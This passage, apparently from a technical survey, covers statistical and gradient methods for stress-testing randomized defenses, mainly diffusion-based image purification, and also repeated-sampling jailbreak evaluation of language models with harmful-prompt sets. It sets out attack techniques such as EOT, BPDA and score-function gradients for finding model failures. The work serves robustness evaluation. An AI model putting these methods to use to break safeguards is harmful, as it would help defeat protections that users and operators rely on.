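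The bias is worst with one run per input. If p is 10%, a single run passes 90% of the time, and each pass gives an estimated survival rate of 100%. The average estimate for ten attempts is therefore 90%, while the true rate is 34.9%. Wang and colleagues report that single runs overstated DiffPure's ten-attempt robustness by 17.9 percentage points. They also considered a face-recognition login that allows five tries. One run per image gave a risk estimate far below the true risk, two runs gave a very noisy estimate, and the estimates settled at five runs.

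An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When N equals M, the formula gives 100% for an input with no failures and 0% for any other. The average over many inputs is worst-of-N robustness and can be accurate, but the estimate for a single input is poor, so it helps to draw more than M runs. *Leak@k* (2025), which measures how much supposedly deleted information a language model reveals in the worst of k answers, samples more than k answers per prompt.

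When M is larger than N, observing no failures in N samples still implies, with 95% confidence, that the survival probability is at least 0.05^(M/N). A best estimate of that probability requires an assumption about how p varies between inputs.

### More inputs or more runs per input

With a fixed budget, every extra run on one input is a run the evaluator cannot spend on another. If T is the total number of runs and each input gets K of them, the variance of the measured average failure rate is

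(K · V_between + V_within) / T

V_between is the variance of p between inputs, and V_within is the average of p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on K, so K = 1 is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a related average over prompts and responses, assuming that obtaining new independent prompts takes no extra resources.

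In System C from the earlier comparison, one input in seven fails 70% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 10%. If an evaluator estimates that rate from 1,000 inputs run once each, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. It rises to 2.5 points with 100 inputs run ten times each, and to 7.8 points with ten inputs run 100 times each. An evaluator who treats all 1,000 runs as independent would report 0.9 points in all three cases.

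This is because repeated runs on one input give information only about that input. Ten inputs may happen to include no fragile ones or three, and repeating the runs cannot show which. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. The same problem arises when different questions have a common source. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for questions that share a passage. A safety test with 20 rewordings of each of 50 harmful requests has the same structure.

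Good inputs are often scarce, though. For a fixed set of questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that drawing two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, however many answers are drawn. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because that changes the behavior under test.

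*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached similar priorities with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance, while differences in instruction wording explained only 2.7%. Its procedure therefore used the budget on new questions first, then on new wordings when the questions ran out.

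When an evaluator compares two versions of a model on the same questions, the effect of question difficulty largely cancels out, so randomness in the answers can become the larger source of noise. Wang measured both sources across many evaluations and found that this was usually the case. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 12 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

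Finding the inputs that can fail requires repeated sampling, unlike measuring an average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ran 5,694 harmful prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so the additional answers, more than 800,000 in all, added almost nothing to the estimate of the average. But they raised the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer from 771 to 1,554.

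Evaluators can save runs by choosing which inputs to sample further. A standard statistical rule, Neyman allocation, gives each input a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes estimating those standard deviations from a small first round. This works for estimating averages but can miss rare failures. An input with a 1% chance of failing on each run passes all of its first five runs 95% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more runs.

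*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* takes the opposite approach and looks for hidden failures among the prompts with clean first rounds. It trained a model on the five-answer results to estimate how likely each prompt was to fail, based on the prompt's meaning and linguistic features, and then ranked the prompts by that estimate. In the top tenth, 40.8% of the prompts failed during the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts with clean first rounds. Checking that tenth uncovered about a quarter of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar failed prompts was much simpler and worked nearly as well. Some of these failures may be labelling errors, since the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers.

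### Testing 300 prompts at once

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. The 30,000 clean runs support three different claims:

- The average p over these 300 prompts is below 0.01%, because the runs can be pooled for an average over a fixed set.
- The p of the worst prompt is below 2.95%, because that prompt had only 100 runs. One prompt that fails 3% of the time would by itself produce an average of 0.01%.
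- Among all the prompts from which the evaluator drew the 300 at random, fewer than 1% would show a failure in 100 runs. For this claim the sample size is 300, however many runs each prompt gets.

If all 300 prompts pass all 100 of their runs, the bound on the worst prompt needs no correction for the number of prompts. A prompt with p above 2.95% would pass all 100 runs less than 5% of the time, and requiring the other 299 prompts to pass as well can only lower the chance of a test with no failures.

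The evaluator needs a correction when some prompts fail and the evaluator describes the others as safe. If all 300 prompts have a p of exactly 0.01% and each gets 29,956 runs, about 15 will have no failures by chance, and the evaluator would wrongly report that p is below 0.01% for each of them. To keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 300. This raises the bound on p from 3/n to 8.7/n. Showing that a selected prompt has a p below 0.01% would then take about 87,000 runs without a failure, or 26 million for the whole set.

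Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 requests. For about a quarter of them, the model gave no harmful reply in 10,000 answers per request. For one such request, chosen in advance, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.03%. The bound that holds for all of these requests together is about 0.09%.

### Deciding where to sample as results arrive

Fixed test sizes waste runs on inputs whose behavior is already clear. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose the next prompt after each result. They start with a probability distribution for each prompt's unknown rate θ of passing, for example by refusing a harmful request. The starting distribution, or prior, is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is flat from 0 to 1 when both equal 1. After r passes in n runs it becomes

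Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

They use these distributions to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold such as 95%. They also estimate how much one more run of each prompt would reduce the uncertainty in that count, and they run the prompt with the largest expected reduction. A variant called Thompson sampling, which uses randomly drawn pass rates in this calculation instead of the current averages, was slightly less efficient.

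On two benchmarks for AI agents, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing every task the same number of times. On one of them, GAIA, whose questions require web searches, a single run answered 17 of 27 questions correctly. In the full analysis, however, the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six.

On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, tested on GPT-4o mini, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs at thresholds of 80% or lower, but the gain disappeared at a threshold of 95%. The difference follows from the Beta distribution. With a flat prior, a prompt that the model always refuses needs 13 runs to establish with 95% probability that its refusal rate is above 80%, and 58 runs to establish that it is above 95%. When nearly every prompt needs 58 runs, the method can save few of them. Tests for rare failures require a refusal rate of 99.99% or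 higher, so the method helps least where tests need the most runs.

The same analysis gives a 90% probability that at least one of the 100 prompts had a refusal rate below 2%. An attacker who used such a prompt would succeed on almost every attempt.

The Bayesian calculation remains valid when evaluators choose prompts in response to earlier results, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval assumes a fixed test size. But the Bayesian results depend on the prior. Suppose 100 prompts are each run ten times without a failure. Under flat, independent priors, each prompt's expected failure rate is 1/12, so the estimated average is 8.3%. The zero-failure bound on the same average, from all 1,000 runs, is 0.3%. An evaluator with good reason to expect rare failures would need a different prior, or a model in which results on one prompt inform the estimates for others. Kher and colleagues treat the prompts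 as independent and leave such models to future work. Their results also apply only to the prompts in the benchmark.

### Retesting an input that an attack has chosen

All of these calculations assume that the evaluator chose the input before seeing the results. An attack instead tries many versions of an input and keeps the one that looks worst. Reporting the worst step therefore counts accidental failures as successful attacks, as in the earlier example of DiffHammer's 150 steps. If the attack has no effect and p stays at 1%, ten runs per step, or 1,500 in total, will almost certainly include at least one failure.

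The measured rate at the chosen step is also inflated. In 47% of such searches, at least one step shows two or more failures in ten runs, which gives an estimated p of 20% or more.

Wang and colleagues argue that no information leaks from the attack into the evaluation, because DiffHammer tests each new version of an image with random draws that the attack has not yet used. That is true of any single step, but taking the minimum over all steps still favours steps with unlucky draws. An evaluator who retests the saved image should fix the number of new runs in advance and exclude the search results from the final count.

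The 1,500 runs do count if the attacker makes them on the live system, for example by submitting every version to a real login page, because the first accidental success lets them in. Retesting matters when the attacker searches on a private copy and submits only the final image.

Choosing the version with the best test result can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safety instruction, each of which leaves p at 6%, and tests each version 50 times. There is a 60% chance that at least one version shows no failures, which gives it a 95% upper bound of 5.8%, below its true failure rate. The developer needs a fresh set of runs on the chosen version before publishing a failure rate for it.

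## Computing gradients through a randomized defense

Rerunning a randomized defense on a saved image measures how often the defense fails on that image, but not whether a better search would have found an image on which it fails more often. Most searches follow the gradient of the loss, which changes from run to run in a randomized defense. If an attack follows poor gradients, it ends on an image with a low per-attempt failure probability p, and the fresh runs give a very accurate estimate of p for that image only.

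### Averaging over draws

Let n stand for everything random in one run, such as the added noise or the position of a crop, and let L(x, n) be the loss on image x in that run. The gradient for one value of n shows how to damage that run, but the next run will use another value. The attacker therefore wants to raise the average loss over all possible draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this by exchanging two operations:

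∇ₓ E[ L(x, n) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(x, n) ] ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(x, nᵢ)

The gradient of an average over the defense's randomness equals the average of the gradients for each random draw. Nobody can compute the full average, so the attacker estimates the gradient by averaging over N draws, taking new ones at every step.

Averaging the gradients from single runs gives the gradient of the average loss if the distribution of the noise n does not depend on the input x and if, for nearly every n, the loss changes smoothly with x and its gradient stays within reasonable bounds. DiffPure meets these conditions, because its noise has the same distribution for every image. A pass-or-fail result does not meet them, because it jumps between 0 and 1. Suppose a system adds standard normal noise to a score x and fails whenever the total is above zero. At x = 0 it fails half the time, and raising x by 0.1 increases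 that to 54%. But a tiny change in x almost never alters the result of a single run, so every single-run gradient is zero, and so is their average. Attacks get around this by using a smooth loss computed from the classifier's scores.

An attack on a randomized defense has to use new random draws at each step. The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried on their random-resizing defense used a small fixed set of patterns and left the defense with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to those patterns. Their EOT attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image in all ten test runs. They also re-tested a defense that randomly switches off neurons, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step computed from a single draw. They averaged the gradient over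 ten draws per step and fixed a numerical fault in the gradients, which reduced that defense's accuracy to 0% as well.

### How many draws a step needs

The standard error of a gradient averaged over N draws falls as 1/√N. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of each gradient component, so an attacker needs to know how often that sign is wrong. For example, a component's gradient might have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 across draws, with a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

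| Draws per step | Steps with the wrong sign | Average distance reached, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 77% |
| 100 | 16% | 94% |

The last column assumes a budget of 8/255, many steps of 2/255, and a gradient whose mean and spread stay constant. If every step had the right sign, the pixel value would move to the edge of the budget and stay there, but with one draw per step it moves back and forth and most of the budget goes unused.

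Smaller steps can also help without extra draws, because they average the noise over time. With steps of 0.5/255 and still one draw per step, the same component reaches 65% of the budget on average. Momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each new one, has a similar effect. Both methods need more steps.

Kassis and colleagues measured the noise on one CIFAR-10 image under DiffPure. For each value of N, they computed the averaged gradient 20 times and recorded how far apart the results lay. The spread fell steeply up to about 64 draws and little after that. This roughly matches the square-root rule, by which going from 10 draws to 64 removes 60% of the standard error, and going on to 128 removes 29% of what is left. Earlier attacks had typically used only 10 to 20 draws. Running the draws in parallel makes a large N practical. On one A100 GPU, a gradient from 128 draws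 took about 53 seconds in parallel, compared with 36 minutes one after another.

### Expected loss is not the probability of error

EOT raises the average loss, but the evaluator wants to know p, and a perturbation that causes a higher average loss can cause fewer failures. Suppose one perturbation lowers the probability that a two-label classifier gives to the correct label to 40% in every run. Every run fails, and the average cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is 0.92. A second perturbation lowers the probability to 0.01% in one run out of five and leaves it at 90% in the others. Only 20% of runs fail, but the average loss is 1.93. An attack that maximizes average loss would select the second perturbation.

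The attack's loss should also match the way the system decides. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied classifiers that apply random series of transformations to several copies of an image and average the resulting scores. Ordinary EOT instead computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses. They tuned such a defense to be as robust as they could make it and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The defense kept 70.8% accuracy against EOT with cross-entropy loss and 6.3% against their own attack.

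Their attack averaged the raw scores before taking the gap between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong one. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections and combined several momentum terms. The momentum method without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and weighting without momentum lowered it only to 51%, so most of the improvement came from handling noisy gradients better. On CIFAR-10 the full attack made a much smaller difference, lowering accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%.

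When an attacker makes N independent attempts on one image, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This rises with p for every N, so the perturbation with the highest p is the best choice. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that an attacker who needs only one success in several tries would want a very different attack, but that is not true in this case.

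An attack that stops too early can also miss high values of p. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks built for deterministic classifiers, usually stops at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defense is randomized. AutoAttack left the tuned defense with 85.5% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack than plain EOT.

### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

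Some defenses contain steps that gradients cannot pass through. Rounding colour values to a few levels, for instance, gives a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step when computing the output and replaces it with a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. If the step g returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity, which leaves the image unchanged:

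∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes would mean attacking a different system. Athalye and colleagues found that this was completely ineffective against one defense and, against another, many times less effective than using the substitute only in the backward pass.

BPDA worked well against several defenses from 2018. One re-encoded every colour value as a string of ones and zeros, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Another defense rebuilt each picture from small patches of clean images. This step is random and non-differentiable, and EOT together with BPDA broke the defense completely.

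However, a step can return nearly the same image and still have a gradient very different from the identity's. When an attacker alters the input, the output of a purifier that removes most perturbations barely changes, but the identity substitute passes every alteration through intact. If a transformation shifts the image ten pixels to the right, the identity also assigns each part of the gradient to the wrong pixel, ten places away from the one that caused it.

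Sitawarin and colleagues measured how the source of the gradient affects an attack on BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defense that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. Raff and colleagues, who proposed BaRT in 2019, had tested it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and attacked it on Imagenette with 40 steps of PGD and EOT, changing only the source of the gradient.

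| Source of the gradient | Accuracy, full defense | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained substitutes (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact for every transformation | not applicable | 26.1% |

In the right-hand column, 39 points of apparent robustness came from the trained substitutes, which did worse than the identity. One likely cause is their small size, which let each output pixel depend only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away. They therefore could not imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. The substitutes had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. One inaccurate substitute in a chain of transformations can make the whole gradient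 inaccurate.

The original code and model were not public, so these figures do not measure the robustness of the original BaRT. The rows can be compared with each other because they all use the same model. Sitawarin and colleagues advise designers to use only differentiable transformations, which makes a defense easier to test but does not by itself make it safer. An evaluator given a system with non-differentiable parts can still use exact gradients for the rest.

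### Long random chains and memory

Diffusion purification is differentiable, but ordinary backpropagation through it requires storing the intermediate values of every layer in every denoising step. If one step needs 1 gigabyte, 100 steps need 100 gigabytes, and 20 parallel draws need 2 terabytes. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this memory requirement.

The adjoint method treats denoising as a differential equation. It solves a companion equation for the gradient while reconstructing the intermediate images backward, so it stores almost nothing. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors that accumulate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the method on SODEF, a defense that has no diffusion model and is small enough for ordinary differentiation. Robust accuracy was 57.8% with adjoint gradients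 and 49.3% with gradients from ordinary differentiation. The same classifier scored 53.7% without SODEF, so the defense lowered robust accuracy, but the adjoint method made it appear to raise it.

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process for systems that are too large to differentiate in full. The surrogate removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 100. The attacker differentiates the surrogate and then tests the finished image on the full system. In Lee and Kim's tests on DiffPure, this method was far more effective than the adjoint method. However, it still uses the gradient of a slightly different system, and Kassis and colleagues found that exact gradients lowered DiffPure's majority-vote robustness by another four points.

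Checkpointing computes exact gradients with much less memory. The software stores only the image after each denoising step, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 numbers. During the backward pass, it reruns one step from its stored image, differentiates it, discards the intermediate values and moves to the step before. This adds roughly one extra forward pass through the chain.

The rerun has to reproduce the original run, including its noise. In DiffPure, each step adds noise that does not depend on the image, so the noise does not affect that step's derivative once the starting image is known. Failing to replay the noise therefore does little harm if the software stores the image at the start of every step. Replaying it matters if the software stores only every tenth image, because new noise would produce different images in between, or if the defense uses randomness in a more complicated way. Kassis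 and colleagues record how each random draw was generated and replay it.

They also found larger faults in earlier attack code:

- A common software library rounds the time variable slightly differently from ordinary arithmetic. If the rerun ignores this, the mismatch grows along the chain, and at DiffPure's usual 100 steps the error was as large as the gradient itself.
- Some purifiers steer the denoising by comparing each intermediate image with the original input. The input then affects the result by a second route, which earlier attacks had left out. One purifier, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering, so its original evaluation had no meaningful gradient to follow.
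- The code for DiffHammer ran the chain with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.

All three faults make a defense look safer, and none of them produces an error message. Kassis and colleagues check that every image recomputed during the backward pass matches the stored one exactly. Another test fixes the noise, moves the input a tiny distance in a random direction, and compares the change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. It catches both missing routes and rounding faults. An exact gradient for each draw removes these errors but not the randomness between draws, so the attack still needs EOT.

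### Do averaged gradients cancel out?

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients can fail even with many draws, a problem they call the gradient dilemma. If some random draws are vulnerable to one perturbation and the rest to another, their gradients point in different directions and the average may not help the attacker against either group. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the random purification moves a point towards one of two neighbouring clusters, so the useful direction for the attacker is sometimes horizontal and sometimes vertical.

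Their Theorem 1 covers two groups, each with a loss that has a single peak. Under the theorem, attacking the average is less effective than attacking one group if the two peaks are far enough apart, given their height and how sharply the loss falls away. However, the proof compares the average loss over both groups with the loss on one group alone, leaving out the other group's loss, which can be strongly negative. The conclusion therefore does not directly apply to failure probabilities.

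In a small example, two groups are equally common. Each group's loss is 2 at its own best perturbation and falls by half the squared distance from it, and the standard logistic curve turns loss into failure probability. The theorem applies once the two best perturbations are 4 units apart. At a distance of 4.1, the averaged attack ends up halfway between them and makes 47% of runs fail, while an attack on one group makes 44% fail. At a distance of 8, the halfway point makes about 0.25% of runs fail, while an attack on one group still makes 44% fail. The dilemma is therefore possible, but it begins at a greater distance than the theorem suggests. An attacker who maximized p itself would pick one group at a distance of 8, so expected loss and p disagree here too.

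DiffHammer, the attack Wang and colleagues built on this idea, estimates which draws share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images, then backpropagates the result through the purifier once, using a single representative draw. It came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps, while ordinary attacks often failed to do so in 150. The advantage mostly disappeared on adversarially trained classifiers.

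Kassis and colleagues reply that the groups are not fixed. They argue that an attack with correct gradients changes what the purifier produces, so it can turn draws that resisted at first into failures without selective weighting. They repaired the gradients in both attacks and compared them on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Under majority voting on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke three more images than the standard attack. On GDMP, a purifier that uses steering, it broke 22 fewer.

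These results support the reply for majority voting. For the worst of ten runs they are mixed, because DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the standard attack on DiffPure but two fewer on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but a gap of 18 images is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The theoretical reply is also incomplete, because the correct gradient of an average is itself an average, and an attack that follows it can still settle between two peaks. Faulty gradients clearly explain part of DiffHammer's original lead, but they may not explain all of it. An evaluator can run both attacks, for each input keep the image that is worse for the defense, and retest it with fresh runs.

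### Gradients for sampled text

A language model breaks the first condition for EOT, because the input changes the probability of each token. Sampling also picks one token or another with nothing in between, so no gradient passes through the choice. The score-function estimator, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, differentiates the probabilities instead. Let y be a sampled answer, let R(y) be 1 if the judge labels it a failure and 0 if not, and let x be the numbers that represent the input inside the model. The failure probability is the sum of P(y | x) · R(y) over all possible answers. R does not depend on x, and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, so

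∇ₓ E[ R(y) ] = E[ R(y) · ∇ₓ log P(y | x) ]

The evaluator samples answers, has them judged and averages the term on the right. The estimate is correct on average and targets p rather than a substitute loss. The judge can be a person or a keyword rule because it doesn't need to be differentiable.

The drawback is that the gradient estimate has high variance when failures are rare. In the simplest case, the model either fails or refuses, and a single score u sets the probability of failure, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The true gradient with respect to u is p(1 − p). Each sampled failure contributes 1 − p to the estimate and each refusal contributes zero, so the standard deviation of one sample, relative to the true gradient, is √((1 − p)/p). At p = 1% that is about ten, so a relative error of 10% takes about 9,900 answers, the same number needed to measure p itself that precisely. At p = 0.1%, a batch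 of 100 answers contains no failures 90% of the time, which makes the estimated gradient zero.

A common remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from R, which leaves the average unchanged because the gradient of log P averages to zero. In the example, using p as the baseline removes all of the variance when p is 50% but only 2% of it when p is 1%, so it helps little when failures are rare. Long answers add more noise because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. If the first token decides whether the model complies, hundreds of later tokens contribute only random variation. When a model rarely fails, a gradient search can make no progress simply because none of the sampled answers were failures.

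### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defense withstands attacks because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
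- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The paper that proposed the ones-and-zeros encoding had already reported the second sign. Its gradient attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for another model left it with only 67%.

Random defenses make these signs harder to interpret. If every point near an image has a 0.1% chance of failure, then trying 100,000 random points once each will produce about 100 accidental failures. Small differences between attacks can also be noise, because with 256 images and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points. Athalye and colleagues add that the list may not catch every case.

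*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that passed many such checks. The network turns an image into a set of internal features, adds random noise to them 100 times and returns the most common label. If too few of the 100 labels agree, it rejects the image. Under 100 steps of PGD with ordinary single-draw gradients, accuracy without rejection was 54.0%. With EOT, it was 54.4% for 10 draws and 54.6% for 50 and 100. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the ordinary gradients were reliable.

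That conclusion is plausible for this defense. The noise enters near the end of the network, and training penalized differences between noisy and noise-free predictions, so single-draw gradients probably agree well. But the result shows only that more draws did not help this attack, not that the attack was close to the best one. When Addepalli and colleagues ran six attacks, all from 2020 or earlier, and counted an image as broken if any succeeded, accuracy without rejection fell to 51.0%. Among accepted images, it fell from 65.7% to 56.2%.

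Several of their checks also left out the randomness. When they tried more steps, more restarts or several attacks on one image, they reused the same noise vectors, which keeps accidental failures from accumulating. They switched the noise off for the tests with larger budgets. These checks are evidence about the underlying network, but they don't show whether the noise hides anything.

### Testing whether the attack has converged

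An evaluator can vary the number of draws and steps together, for example 10, 40 and 160 draws per step with 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. The evaluator tests every combination on the same images and scores each final image with the same number of fresh runs. If more draws or more steps still raise the average p by more than its standard error, the published figure understates the risk. Varying only the draws isn't enough, because the results of an attack that stops after 40 steps may look stable however many draws it uses. On the random-transformation defense, Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off, whereas ten are often enough for a deterministic classifier.

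This is slow for diffusion purification. Kassis and colleagues report 17 seconds for a gradient from ten draws, so 1,000 steps would take 4.7 hours per image. A test set of 256 images would take one processor about 50 days. Thirty images would take about six days and would be enough to show whether the curve is still changing.

A flat curve is evidence only about the loss and optimizer that produced it. The feature-smoothing defense lost less than 0.1 points when PGD went from 100 to 1,000 steps, yet the six attacks together found more failures. The evaluator should repeat at least part of the grid with momentum and with a second loss, such as the score gap that Sitawarin and colleagues used.

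## How estimates for diffusion purification fell under better tests

In 2022 Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. By 2025 other researchers had lowered this to 10% for the same defense, dataset and budget. They used better gradients, other attack algorithms, a stricter metric and a larger classifier, and most changed several of these at once. The effect of each change can therefore be isolated only by comparing results that differ in a single respect.

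### Gradients and attack algorithms

Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure in 2023 on 512 images. Their main attack took 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and averaged 20 random draws at each step, and they repeated each measurement five times. It left 74.4% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients, which Nie and colleagues had also used, and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack, the attack in the original evaluation, left 63.6% with surrogate gradients. Adding the original result gives all four combinations:

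| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 63.6% | 46.8% |

Replacing only the gradients in the original test lowers the estimate by 7 points, and replacing only the attack (AutoAttack, with PGD) raises it by 4. Replacing both lowers it by 24. An evaluator who tried one change at a time would have concluded that the original estimate was roughly right. One likely reason the changes have a larger effect together is that AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, which may be accidental, so better gradients help it less. PGD follows its gradients for all 200 steps, so it makes little progress if they are wrong.

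The correction was larger for GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising towards the original input. Lee and Kim measured 75.6% accuracy under attack with BPDA, which ignores the purifier's own gradient, and 24.1% with surrogate gradients. Under BPDA, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% whether it used no steering, steering by pixel differences or steering by structural similarity. With surrogate gradients, it scored 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with pixel differences and 6.9% with structural similarity. Steering probably lowers robustness because the original input contains the perturbation, so staying close to it preserves the perturbation. Steering also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.7% to as much as 93.8%, so a designer who relied on BPDA would probably have chosen the least robust version.

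DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li, adds an extra loss at every denoising step and computes gradients through the whole purifier. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9%, almost 24 points below the original figure. Kassis and colleagues later ran AutoAttack without the extra losses, using exact gradients averaged over 128 draws, and got 48.1%. The difference is about three images in their sample of 256, so nearly all of the 24-point drop came from better gradients. AutoAttack can therefore work well on DiffPure when its gradients are good enough.

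These figures are for WideResNet-28-10, the smaller of the two standard classifiers. On the larger one, WideResNet-70-16, Lee and Kim's surrogate attack left DiffPure with 51.1% robust accuracy. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used the same numbers of images, steps and draws, but with exact gradients, and got 45.8%. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so this attack had apparently converged.

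### Ordinary errors in the worst of ten runs

In 2024 Wang and colleagues changed both the attack and the metric. They ran their DiffHammer attack on 512 images with the larger classifier, for up to 150 steps with ten draws each, and reported average and worst-of-ten robustness. They also measured each defense with no attack. Besides DiffPure and GDMP, they tested LM (likelihood maximization), which adjusts an image until a diffusion model assigns it a higher likelihood.

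| Defense | No attack, average | No attack, worst of ten | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 76.6% | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| GDMP | 93.3% | 83.8% | 41.6% | 27.5% |
| LM | 87.8% | 74.6% | 16.2% | 8.0% |

The 22.7% figure alone can make the attack look more effective than it was, because 23% of the images failed at least once in ten runs without any perturbation. If those images also fail under attack, the perturbations broke about 54% of the images rather than 77%, and ordinary errors account for almost a third of the failures.

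Most ordinary errors occur on a minority of images, so the per-attempt failure probability p is much higher for some unaltered images than for others. If every image had the average failure rate of 9%, only 39% would pass all ten runs, but 76.6% did. An operator could reduce part of the resubmission risk by improving accuracy on the images that fail most often, even without defending against attacks.

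The baseline accuracy without an attack matters more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DiffHammer cut DiffPure's accuracy in the worst of ten runs from 26.5% to 4.7% at a budget of 4/255. The attack added 22 points to a failure rate that was already above 73%. On Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, worst-of-ten accuracy fell from 95.3% to 31.3% at the same budget, and nearly all of the failures came from the attack.

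The comparison is still not quite fair, because the no-attack figures appear to come from a single set of ten runs per image, while the attacked figures are the lowest found over all the steps. The perturbations may therefore have contributed less than 54 points. A fair baseline would rerun the unaltered image as many times as the attack does and also take the lowest result.

To show that single runs overstate robustness, Wang and colleagues write that DiffPure has a single-run estimate of 41.7% and a true ten-attempt robustness of 59.6%. They have probably swapped the labels, because these figures would mean that the single run understated robustness. Neither number matches the DiffPure results in their main table, where average and worst-of-ten robustness differ by 19.9 points, compared with 17.9 in the text.

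The low score for LM also applies only to the purifier. LM's designers paired it with a classifier built from a diffusion model, but Wang and colleagues tested it with an ordinary one. They suspect that the original system gets most of its robustness from its own classifier.

### Corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues published *DiffBreak* at NeurIPS 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They repaired the gradient code used in earlier attacks, then tested 256 images with the larger classifier, using up to 100 steps with ten draws each. AutoAttack with the repaired gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 17.2% in the worst of ten runs and 39.5% by majority vote. For GDMP, the figures were 7.0% and 16.8%.

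The lowest worst-of-ten figure for DiffPure, 10.2%, comes from the same tests, which ran DiffHammer with repaired gradients. The original version of DiffHammer gave 22.7%. Kassis and colleagues emphasize the standard attack, but 10.2%, with a standard error of about two points, is the best available upper limit on DiffPure's robustness.

Their comparison with earlier results appears to swap two figures from Wang and colleagues' paper. For the plain PGD attack, they list 36.9% for DiffPure and 31.1% for GDMP, but the original paper has these the other way round. With the correct figures, the drop from the earlier plain attack to the repaired one is about 14 points for DiffPure instead of 20, and about 30 points for GDMP instead of 24.

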